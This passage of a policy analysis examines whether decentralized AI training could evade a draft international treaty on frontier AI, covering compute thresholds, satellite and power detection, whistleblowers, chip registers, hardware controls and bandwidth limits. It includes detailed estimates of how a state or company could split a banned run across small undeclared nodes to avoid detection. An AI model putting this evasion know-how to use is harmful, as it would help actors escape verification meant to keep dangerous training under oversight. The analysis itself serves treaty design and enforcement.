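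The arguments about access and power are weaker. People can already download very good models, and Marin publishes its data, code and failures without a volunteer network. Long's paper also concedes that participants with more compute would have more influence. Owners of large data centers could join, so a shared network might reproduce much of the existing concentration of power.

#### The "No-Off Problem"

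Long says the core risk of the proposal is that such a model would be hard to switch off. A few people can cut the power to a data center, but a model on a fully decentralized network keeps running as long as the remaining nodes hold all of its parts. The money contributors earn from the model gives them a reason to stay and gives others a reason to join.

Long suggests that in an emergency, outsiders could stop a dangerous run by joining it and sending bad updates until training failed. This would work if the network checked only a sample of the contributions. If it could check all of them with little computation, the only remaining option might be to physically disrupt the communication lines. Long nevertheless argues that decentralization lowers the overall risk, because training would be public, many participants would have to agree to changes, and nobody could copy the whole model and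 remove its safeguards.

Sending bad updates does not look like a dependable way to stop a run. Networks need good checks to keep out cheats, and better checks would catch more of the bad updates. Developers could also restart from a saved copy, and bad updates would do nothing against a model that had already finished training. Public training makes a dangerous run easier to notice, but someone must still be able to stop it. Every large public run so far has had an operator who could.

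### Does decentralized training break compute thresholds?

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in 2024 that it might, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. The argument has five premises:

1. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers, including startups. Lawmakers then have to raise it.
2. Developers also learn to do more with the same compute, so a higher threshold soon misses capable models. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.
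3. New methods can make smaller models more capable. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably have fallen outside California's SB 1047.
4. Decentralized training lets a developer divide a run among several facilities. If data centers have to identify only customers above a certain amount of compute, the rule tells an evader how small to make each part.
5. Nearly everyone in AI would benefit from better decentralized training. Large companies are short of power, startups and universities want to pool their chips, and Chinese developers face export controls. The methods are therefore likely to improve.

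Ball concludes that thresholds are a reasonable temporary way to single out the few largest developers, but a poor basis for lasting regulation. Ball also thinks governments should assume they do not control AI, and fears that trying to control it would drive development underground.

In 2024, Ball did not know whether a run could span different companies' data centers, long distances or different types of chips. Experiments have since shown that all three are possible, at least on a moderate scale. Ball also thought a network of personal computers like Folding@home was unlikely to train frontier models, and that still seems right.

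The first three premises would hold even if everyone trained at a single site. Decentralization adds compute structuring, a way around rules that apply to each facility or customer separately. A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional thinks the damage goes well beyond thresholds. The reader argues that decentralized training could remove the option of enforcing safety rules by shutting off a company's data center, which is milder than jailing its staff.

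Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the opposing view of two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. Only about a dozen companies own data centers that can supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several locations, so governments can track their chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute and could share that information. Anyone building in secret would need sites too large to hide and fiber links whose construction would be visible. The article adds, however, that reinforcement learning needs less communication and might make both large sites and new fiber unnecessary.

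Heim and Pilz's reply is convincing for frontier models. It is consistent with Kryś and colleagues' point that low-communication methods change where the chips can be but not how many a developer needs. Kryś and colleagues add that the largest companies can also adopt any improvement in these methods, so small developers gain no lasting advantage.

The reply does not work for a threshold as low as the draft treaty's. If Rahman's estimates are roughly right, passing 10²⁵ FLOP takes a few hundred chips and ordinary internet connections, without new fiber or a large site. Thousands of organizations could own that many chips, so a list of a dozen companies would not help. Ball's criticism therefore applies mainly to low thresholds, which a treaty meant to stop progress would need.

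### Why a company would hesitate and a government might not

At 10²⁵ FLOP, training across small sites costs about three times as much as training at one site. In a free market, a company gains nothing from the extra spending, because a competitor can train an equally good model for a third of the cost. Rahman calls the cost "economically unpalatable" under current conditions. Existing laws do not make it worthwhile, because complying with California's SB 53, which sets penalties of up to $1 million, is far cheaper than spending billions on a hidden network.

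A ban would change the calculation, since a company's only alternative to an expensive model would be no model. The $31 million in hardware for the 10²⁵ run is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. Cost alone would not stop a large AI company, but the company would have other reasons to hold back. Its existing chips are in well-known data centers, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies that could notice a violation. The company would also have trouble earning money from a model it could not admit to having trained.

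A government could use a secret model for military or intelligence work, so it would not need customers. It might start a secret run because it suspected a rival of doing the same, and it can order its employees to keep quiet. A major power could afford even the $3.8 billion that Rahman estimates for the 10²⁶ run.

Getting the chips would be harder for most governments, because they have to import them from a few companies. China has its own supply. Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. That was about 3% of the shipments counted, but 1.75 times the number of chips in Rahman's largest simulated network. Export controls would not prevent a country with its own supply from cheating, though treaty inspectors at its chip factories might.

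MIRI expects a treaty to deter governments because the parties would locate most existing chips at the start, protect whistleblowers, and inspect suspicious sites. It argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes and that some technician would eventually report it. That may be true of the largest runs, but a 34-node network needs far fewer people, and a government could choose them from staff who already work on secret projects.

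A government could carry out such a run without a technical breakthrough. If it already had the chips and began when a treaty took effect, it could have a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP model about two years later. But companies in the United States and China already have stronger models, and those two governments would gain more by secretly continuing to train one of them.

### Starting from a downloaded model

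Evaders without a frontier company can also skip most of the training by starting from one of the many good models whose parameters developers have published. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that downloadable models like DeepSeek's were "not too far behind" the leading closed ones in quality. A treaty could stop new releases but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

A single undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40% of its 8-bit peak speed, would reach the draft treaty's lower limit for further training, 10²³ FLOP, in about three months. An evader could therefore break this rule without distributed training. Adding a second cluster of the same size would cut the time to about six weeks.

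Memory is a bigger obstacle than compute. Training all the parameters of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7,400 gigabytes of memory, nearly six times what 16 H100s have. The model would have to be split across several nodes, which causes heavy traffic between them. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because the nodes that generate attempts do most of the computing and store only the parameters. At 8 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes and fit into one node.

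More training does not guarantee a better model, however. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. They could not tell whether the cause was the distributed setup or a wider weakness in reinforcement learning methods. An evader can therefore download a good model but can't be sure that further training will improve it.

Volunteers have little practical reason to train large models from scratch while they can download existing ones for free. Covenant-72B took dozens of contributors months of work to roughly match a model that Meta had released for free in 2023. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to matter more if companies stop publishing their models, which a strict treaty would probably require.

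## Could inspectors find a training run spread over many small sites?

A government that runs a secret network may refuse to let inspectors in, so other countries would have to start with methods that don't need its permission. Arms control experts call these national technical means, and spy satellites are the classic example. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, apply the term to AI and list remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They concede that these methods have trouble when the chips are spread across several smaller sites. The problem is far worse for some methods than for others. Satellites miss small sites entirely, but whistleblower programs can benefit when an evader adds sites, because more people then know about them.

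### Satellite images and power use

AI chips turn their electricity into heat, and cooling equipment is the main thing that distinguishes a data center from other buildings in a satellite image. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this clue fades as sites shrink, and concludes that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents but are much harder to detect below that. The table adds a node at the draft treaty's limit for undeclared clusters.

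| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | The whole facility fits in a 12-meter container |
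| 16 | About 20 kW | Less than a sixth of the row above | Uses as much power as sixteen households |

Survey data on American commercial buildings support the table. Cooling towers are used at 43% of buildings larger than 18,500 m² but at only 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. Packaged air conditioners like those that cool 100 H100s are used at 43% of all commercial buildings.

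The figure of 10,000 also rests on a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. The largest one it missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the method starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But an agency would have to improve on the 10,000-chip limit about 600-fold to find a node with 16 chips.

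Training sites are also hard to pick out from electricity records. A power company can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw that much, as do many factories and cryptocurrency mines. At 100 kilowatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of businesses in the United States alone use power on a similar scale. Inspectors would also need the power companies' cooperation, which a cheating government could forbid.

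Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more pessimistic about mid-sized sites. They think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly the power used by 5,500 American homes. They also note that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued, a site drawing the same power would have about 2.5 times as much computing capacity after two years, so the smallest site inspectors could detect would hold more H100-equivalents.

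All of these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten write that under active concealment, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. This uncertainty comes more from missing information than from evidence of hidden sites. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is the upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, and the likely size could be far smaller.

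A developer could avoid satellite detection without distributing its training. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, about 200 H100s in one building could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in the 740 days that Rahman allows, and about 2,000 could perform 10²⁶. Both sites would use well under 10 megawatts. Rahman's network of 34 nodes needs 544 chips to do the same training work as those 200. The extra chips mainly give the evader legal cover. Finding a secret building with 200 H100s would be enough to establish a violation of the draft treaty, but anyone may own an undeclared cluster of 16.

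### Network traffic

When a model trains at one site, the chips exchange gradients inside the building, where outsiders can't observe the traffic. A distributed run has to send updates between sites over public networks, where monitors could look for them.

Internet monitors would have little to recognize, however. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained alone for about 38 minutes between exchanges, while chips inside a data center exchange gradients about once a second. Kryś and colleagues think developers could obscure even the pattern of these infrequent exchanges. Nearly all internet traffic is also encrypted, so monitors can see only its volume, timing and destination, which developers can disguise without slowing the training. Rahman therefore rates monitoring by internet providers "very low" in effectiveness against both states and non-state groups, and rates its burden on everyone else as medium.

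Rahman calculates that a run above 10²⁵ FLOP needs less than 40 Mbit/s per node, which is below the average American upload speed of 57 Mbit/s. Homes rarely use their full speed for long, however, so the traffic would be less ordinary than this comparison suggests. A node that sent 40 Mbit/s around the clock would upload about 430 gigabytes a day, or 13 terabytes a month. That would be odd for a household, though not for a business that stores video or backs up its data online. Internet providers' records might therefore help inspectors check a house they already suspect, but using them to begin a search would produce many false leads.

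Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about runs on rented chips. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies verify customers' identities, record how much computing and data each job uses, and share the records of large jobs with one another or a regulator. The companies or the regulator could then see that several moderate jobs at different companies are parts of one training run.

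This could work against a company that rents thousands of chips, but small nodes undermine the assumption about the number of providers, because a cloud company can rent out 16 chips without being able to host a frontier run. Rahman's 10²⁴ FLOP run needs only two such nodes. A developer who owns the chips would not appear in the records. Seferis and Fist also aim only to delay evaders. They assume a developer wants to finish within about 18 months and consider the problem solved if training takes three years or more, but Rahman's evader takes two years.

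### Whistleblowers

Secret projects also fail because people talk. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list three ways to use this: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and spying. None of them needs new technology. They don't depend on the size of a site, so Baker and colleagues expect them to keep working when training is spread over small clusters. They expect inspectors to have trouble finding such clusters if they are undeclared.

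Large AI projects have many potential informants. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google 1,254 for Gemini, and these lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centers. But these companies had no reason to keep their teams small. Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems may take over much of the work, and a project that starts with published methods and software could also need fewer people.

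Rahman argues that distributing a run makes it more vulnerable to whistleblowers, because someone has to buy, install and maintain the equipment at every site. That is convincing for a network of thousands of nodes, but Rahman's figures suggest a much smaller effect for the runs that would break the lower thresholds. A 34-node network would have a hardware failure about every four days, which one or two technicians could handle. The 4,706-node network would have 36 failures a day, enough to occupy 18 people if each could fix two a day. Installing all its nodes within six months would take nearly 40 crews, each finishing one node per working day.

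The next table shows how much the number of insiders matters. The headcounts are guesses that include a small research team, and the two reporting rates are illustrative. Each insider has a 1% chance per year of reporting the project at the higher rate and a 0.1% chance at the lower one, which is perhaps closer to the rate for carefully chosen government staff.

| Run | Nodes | Insiders (guess) | Chance of a report in 740 days at 1% a year | At 0.1% a year |
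|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 20 | 33% | 4% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 200 | 98% | 33% |

If these guesses are even roughly right, a treaty body could probably detect a private network at the 10²⁶ level from its staff numbers, but could not rely on this method at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵.

Rewards could raise the reporting rate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Rahman reports that the US Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same reward system to violations of chip export controls, and suggests extending it to unauthorized training.

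Whistleblower rewards are less persuasive to people who would have to flee their country to collect them. Rahman rates whistleblower programs "high" against non-state groups and "low" against states, since a program run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, so that a government can't simply block their messages. But the government would have to cooperate with these meetings, and it probably wouldn't include the staff of a secret project.

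### Purchases and payments

Buying hardware for each node also leaves financial records. Banks in many countries must report suspicious transactions, and investigators already look for people who split large sums into smaller ones. Wasil and colleagues propose having banks also report unusual purchases of AI hardware and comparing those reports with customs records. They cite a bribery case from the early 2010s in which a single bank's report led to arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

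Rahman considers financial intelligence very well suited to finding distributed training and says purchases on the scale of these networks are easy to detect when a private buyer makes them in a market economy. Rahman's example is the $441 million of hardware for a run like Llama 3.1-405B. A private buyer would indeed find that sum hard to explain. But the two nodes for the 10²⁴ run cost $1.6 million, an ordinary purchase for a university or a medium-sized company. The 34-node network falls between these cases, requiring 34 similar purchases of about $900,000 each. An investigator might notice the repetition if the payments led back to one buyer.

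Inspectors could not rely on existing records to find such a network. If about a million AI chips are unaccounted for, the 544 in the 34-node network are about one in every 1,800 of them. Epoch AI traced more than three quarters of all AI chips to an owner, but its catalog of large data centers covers the locations of only 15%. Wasil and colleagues suggest watching for sudden surges in a country's chip imports, but 544 chips would not stand out in a country that buys tens of thousands. If a treaty created a chip registry, small numbers of missing chips would be easier to notice.

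Financial records are least useful for finding a training run by a government, which can pay from a secret budget through banks it controls. If the government also makes its own chips, foreign customs records won't show them either.

### Short-notice inspections

A treaty could give its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious place, known in arms control treaties as a challenge inspection. Rahman rates this measure "medium" against both states and non-state groups.

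As a precedent, Rahman says that the United States and Russia carried out such inspections 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022 under New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. This overstates the record. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors visited missile, submarine and air bases and other facilities covered by the treaty to check what the host country had declared. They had no right to search a building on suspicion that it hid a missile. The inspections also stopped in March 2020, when both countries paused them because of the coronavirus, and Russia suspended its cooperation with them in August 2022, as PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* recounts. The treaty expired in February 2026.

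The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, since it lets any member state request a challenge inspection of another. According to the American Chemical Society, these inspections can take place at any location in any member state. But no country requested one in the convention's first quarter century, even though chemical weapons were used in Syria during that time. Governments have therefore agreed to allow inspections of undeclared sites before, but they have been reluctant to request them.

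Inspectors would also need to know where to go. If a network's nodes were hidden among a million possible buildings and inspectors chose 18 buildings a year at random, their chance of finding at least one node within two years would be about 1 in 800 for a network of 34 nodes and about 1 in 6 for a network of 4,706. Like whistleblower programs, inspections work better against networks with more sites. Against a small network, they are useful mainly for following up a tip.

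### What one node would prove

Rahman warns in the paper's introduction that inspectors who find a node might be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run, but in the analysis of countermeasures expects a single node to yield evidence that exposes the whole operation. Either outcome is possible, depending on what the inspectors can read.

From the outside, a node is a lawful cluster of 16 chips, similar to what many researchers own. But if inspectors can examine its memory, they may find a copy of the whole model, because every node holds one in most of Rahman's configurations. In the 34-node run, the model has 160 billion parameters, and one node alone would need about ten years to give it the optimal amount of training. If the model performed far better than a few months of training on 16 chips could explain, either other nodes had contributed or the owner had started from a published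 model. Inspectors could check whether the owner had done so by comparing the model's parameters with those of published models. They would learn less from a node in the largest simulated runs, where each node holds only half of the model.

If inspectors can't examine the computers directly, they could meter the site's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter at a data center's electricity supply. During ordinary training, power use rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange gradients, about once a second. The detection software tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases where the site was only running finished models for users. When the simulated operator used the most effective of eight disguises,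 the software detected at least 87% of runs within a day. In small-scale tests, that disguise raised the compute needed for training by 93% to 267%.

Those results come from simulated power data for a data center, and small nodes may behave differently. The software searched for rhythms between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but a step in Rahman's 34-node run takes about 18 seconds, since each node takes 19 steps during a transfer of roughly six minutes. The software would need to be adapted and tested again. Inspectors also can't tell from a meter whether a node is working with others.

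Inspectors may not have to prove that a site is part of a larger run. A cluster of 16 H100s passes the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week. If inspectors could show that one such cluster had trained the same model for longer than that without approval, they would have proved a violation. This would be a much smaller offence than a banned run above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it could justify searching the owner's other property and tracing their purchases.

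If inspectors find one site, raiding it immediately could be a mistake. The other sites could keep training, and the raid would warn the people who run them. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections across the whole suspected network instead of visiting the sites one by one.

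## Which treaty rules still work when training is spread out?

Inspectors who find a small group of AI chips can act only if the owner has broken a rule. Most hardware rules in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depend on the term "covered chip cluster", which determines whether the owner has to declare the chips and accept monitoring.

### What counts as one cluster

A cluster is covered if its total computing capacity or its total memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

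- They are physically in the same place.
- The connections between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- Someone has networked them to work together.

A DiLoCo run over home-speed connections meets the third test but not the first two. In Rahman's 34-node run, the nodes are at separate sites, and their 100 Mbit/s connections add up to only 3.4 Gbit/s. But because the nodes are training one model, they form an illegal undeclared cluster of 544 H100-equivalents. The owner would break other rules too. The draft forbids splitting up a covered cluster to avoid registration, rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, and using unmonitored chips for prohibited training.

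Inspectors can apply the first two tests by examining the chips and cables. For the third, they need evidence of what the chips are doing, either from the computers themselves or from an insider. MIRI conceded in April 2026 that the original draft already prohibited distributed training, but that the ban might not be enforceable because the owner of a single small node could deny doing anything wrong.

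The bandwidth test also misses some very fast connections. Suppose two sites have 16 H100s each and a link of exactly 25 Gbit/s. That is not *more* than 25 Gbit/s, so again only the third test makes them one cluster. With the model size and compression that Rahman assumes for a two-node run, an update is about 19 gigabits and would cross this link in 0.8 seconds. A training step takes about 11 seconds, so the sites could merge after every step. (If each site had 1,000 H100s, as in the earlier example of a 25 Gbit/s link, each would be a covered cluster on its own.)

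Lowering the 25 Gbit/s limit enough to catch nodes that communicate at 100 Mbit/s would bring it down to the speed of ordinary home broadband. The test would then no longer distinguish a cluster from any other group of computers on the internet.

The draft is also unclear about which connections to add up. If every node's connection counts, more than 250 nodes at 100 Mbit/s each exceed 25 Gbit/s, so Rahman's largest networks would meet the bandwidth test. But 251 unrelated households with gaming computers could then also count as a covered cluster. The drafters probably did not intend this reading, since MIRI's explanation compares the figure with the speed of a single internet connection.

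### The memory limit

Until April 2026, the definition counted only computing capacity. MIRI then added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount on 16 H100s. A cluster with more than this is now covered however slowly it computes.

Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a node below the old limit could hold a surprisingly large model. Rahman compares several such nodes:

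| Node | H100-equivalents | Memory | Largest model it holds in Rahman's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | 91 billion parameters |
| 16 GH200s | 16 | 2,304 GB | 160 billion |
| 50 A100s | 15.8 | 4,000 GB | 250 billion |

A larger model loses less quality when many replicas merge, and it gains more from a long training run. The new limit rules out the second and third nodes. An evader must then either train a smaller model for too long or split a larger one across several nodes.

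MIRI's two publications give different estimates of the effect. The April 2026 blog post says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many nodes. Rahman's paper, published a month later, gives the same fivefold increase in nodes but estimates that training a 10²⁵ FLOP model would cost about 50% more. The paper's cost estimate is better to use because it refers to a defined amount of training.

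Even so, the paper's two figures are hard to reconcile for full-sized nodes. At Rahman's prices, 170 nodes (five times 34) with 16 H100s each would cost about $137 million, more than four times the original $31 million. A 50% increase would pay for only about 57 such nodes. The figures are easier to reconcile if the evader uses much smaller nodes. With 16 A100s each, 170 nodes would cost about $38 million.

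The amendment also does not affect several of Rahman's runs. The cheapest run above the draft treaty's ban uses two nodes of 16 H100s, which comply with the new limit, as do the nodes in the 10²⁶ run. For 10²⁵ FLOP, the amendment affects the cheapest network at 100 Mbit/s, which uses GH200s, but not the cheapest at 300 Mbit/s, which uses H100s. The memory limit therefore makes mid-sized runs over slow connections more expensive, but it does not close the loophole, as the blog post claims.

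The memory limit would put little burden on other people. Rahman notes that research workstations, standard servers with eight H100s and most rendering farms stay well below 1,280 gigabytes. Newer chips leave less room. By Rahman's figures, each chip in NVIDIA's GB200 system has 192 gigabytes, so the memory limit reduces the number anyone may keep undeclared from seven to six. An eight-chip server of that generation would exceed both limits.

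### Counting chips instead of sites

Scher and Thiergart argue that a treaty body should track AI chips rather than look for data centers. They note that small sites are hard to find and that most data centers have nothing to do with AI. More than 80% of the industry's electricity goes to other work, some of it on secret government networks that no country wants foreigners to inspect. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start there and follow each chip to its destination. They would still monitor data centers, but Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

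Spreading out a run makes a chip count harder to evade, because a distributed run needs more chips than a centralized one for the same result. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by dividing enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips at monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. As the size of a dangerous cluster falls, they expect the first two to remain workable, because inspectors deal with each chip individually, but they expect the search for hidden chips to break down. If the treaty body tracks all new chips, it has to do that search only once, when the treaty begins.

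The draft treaty's chip register would not be complete enough for this, because it would leave out chips in smaller groups. Within 120 days, governments would have to report the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in covered clusters, then update the list at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. For chips in smaller groups, governments would promise only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone assembles a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip as powerful as an H100 but decided against it, because they expected few chips to remain outside the registered clusters.

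That decision looks wrong if a few dozen small nodes can train a banned model. To catch distributed training, a register would have to include small holdings and record who ultimately controls them, so that officials could add up the chips one party keeps in many places. New chips are less of a problem because, under the draft, inspectors would track each one from the factory until it is installed at a declared site. An evader would therefore depend mainly on chips sold before the treaty.

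#### How complete the register would have to be

A small percentage of missing chips can be a large number. If a register missed 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted, 202,000 would be unaccounted for. If it missed 1% of only the 15.7 million with a known owner, the gap would be 157,000. The table compares the 202,000 figure with the needs of Rahman's networks.

| Run | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the world's stock | Networks that a 1% gap could supply |
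|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 0.00016% | About 6,300 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 544 | 0.0027% | About 370 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 75,000 | 0.37% | Between two and three |

The register would have to cover more than 99.997% of the stock to leave too few unregistered chips for even one 10²⁵ run. An inventory of millions of objects in many countries is unlikely to be that accurate. Covering 99.6% would be enough to prevent a 10²⁶ run, which is demanding but more realistic.

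These percentages are for the worst case, in which one evader holds all the missing chips. Many of those chips would instead sit in forgotten university clusters or with small companies, and anyone who tried to buy them up would risk attracting attention. Still, chip tracking depends more on the treaty's thresholds than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. With a lower training threshold, a violation takes fewer chips, so the register has to be more complete.

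The longer a treaty is delayed, the harder it becomes to register enough chips. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so a register with the same percentage of errors would miss three times as many chips as a year earlier, while the number needed for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would not rise. Once a treaty tracked all new chips, the untracked ones would gradually wear out. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, but Rahman's runs last two years, so untracked chips could still complete one.

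Gaming cards, such as those used in the Pluralis-8B run, are another gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring gaming cards would raise serious privacy problems, but they expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice any large-scale attempt to gather them.

### Controls built into the chips

A register records where a chip is supposed to be. Several proposed mechanisms would let the chip itself prove its location or stop working without permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated their readiness in April 2026:

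| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Follow each chip from factory to destruction | Near-term |
| Location verification | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research |
| Time-limited licenses | Slow or stop a chip unless an authority renews its license | Needs research |
| Limits on chip-to-chip communication | Allow fast connections only within an approved group | Speculative inside chips; near-term as external limits on clusters |

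Location verification uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that only this chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than 300 km per millisecond, so a reply after one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 km:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

The survey cites an estimate that a worldwide system for verifying chip locations would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Rahman expects such a system to rule out distributed training if most chips had it, because inspectors could find the nodes, and an alarm would be raised if many chips stopped responding. But every millisecond of ordinary network delay adds 150 km to the possible distance, so the method can show that a chip has left the country but not which building it is in.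 Scher and Thiergart add that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

A time-limited license would work even if nobody knew where the chip was. In one design, a chip runs at 1% of its normal speed once its license expires. A 740-day run would need many renewals, and the licensing authority could refuse them to any owner who would not say where the chips were. Governments may object to this more strongly than engineers do. According to the survey, whoever issues the licenses could disable another country's chips, and proposals to share this power among countries lack detail.

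Rahman writes that limiting communication between chips would block the traffic DiLoCo needs for distributed training, but this depends on how low the limit is. One proposal, which came out of a US government consultation, would restrict a chip to less than 1 gigabyte a second outside its approved group. This is 8 Gbit/s, or 80 times the speed of the connections in Rahman's main simulation. The proposed limit is designed to stop people from building ordinary clusters and would hardly affect a DiLoCo run.

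#### What today's chips can do

NVIDIA's H100 already holds secret keys installed at the factory, checks its own software when it starts, and can produce signed reports about its state. According to the survey, these features are a plausible basis for location checks in software. Rahman is more pessimistic, writing that current hardware lacks location verification, licensing and communication limits, and that these cannot be added to many chips already in use. The two assessments are compatible if the H100 could support location checks but nobody has yet deployed them for a treaty.

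Adding controls to old chips also requires finding them first. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit old chips within one to two years if governments were already tracking them. Built-in controls would therefore help keep registered chips from disappearing but do little about unregistered ones.

### Limits on connections

In Rahman's simulation, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs about 90 times as much at 10 Mbit/s as at 100 Mbit/s. But a government would have to cap everyone's connection at 10 Mbit/s, less than a fifth of today's average American upload speed. If it capped only home connections, an evader could easily pay for a faster line. Rahman calls the burden on society "extreme" and advises against such caps.

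Bandwidth limits are much more promising at declared sites, where inspectors can examine the cables. They would allow a data center to run finished models but not to join a training run. Scher and Thiergart work through an example with Llama 3.1-405B and groups of 128 H100s:

1. In ordinary data parallelism, each group sends about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second.
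2. A group that only answers users' questions receives at most 85 kilobytes of text a second, about 1.5 million times less.
3. Low-communication methods might cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes a second.
4. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second, or 1 Mbit/s, would leave room for the text and make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

The assumed 10,000-fold saving still looks cautious. Covenant-72B cut traffic about 2,200-fold compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step.

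A 1 Mbit/s limit would be awkward to use. Loading the model would take about 75 days, so the operator would need short periods of faster access, perhaps once every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to watch those. Models that produce images or video might need more bandwidth than the limit allows. Reinforcement learning is harder to control this way, because most of the computing goes into generating text, which looks like ordinary use. However, the chips generating the text still have to download model updates, which would take six days for a 32-billion-parameter model.

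These limits could keep a company from secretly using its declared data centers for a distributed run. They have no effect on undeclared nodes.

### Lowering the cluster threshold

If 16 H100s are too many to leave unmonitored, the treaty body could lower the limit. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible next step. An evader would then need at least twice as many nodes, and each would have half the memory, enough for a model of about 45 billion parameters. Two nodes together would be no faster than one node is under the present limit, which would restore the drafters' original margin for the smallest violation.

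A lower limit would be harder to enforce, though. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because they doubted that inspectors could enforce anything lower, and Barnett warns that lowering the limit makes tracking more difficult and more intrusive. At 8 H100-equivalents, a standard server with eight H100s would narrowly stay exempt, but many universities and small companies with newer servers would have to register them.

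Better algorithms would also make the limit less protective. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three to offer the same protection. That is why the draft also restricts research, including research on distributed training that would allow dangerous development outside monitored sites. These restrictions could slow further improvements, but DiLoCo, SparseLoCo and much of the software are already public.

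Raising the training threshold would also protect against distributed runs, but it would permit more powerful models. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in two other proposals, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre. Both would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licenses for clusters above a certain speed. The table shows what one cluster just below each speed limit could do in 740 days, assuming 8-bit training at 40% of peak speed. The last column excludes the losses from distributing a run.

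| Proposal | Largest unmonitored or unlicensed cluster | FLOP in 740 days | Clusters needed to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 8.1 × 10²³ | 2 |
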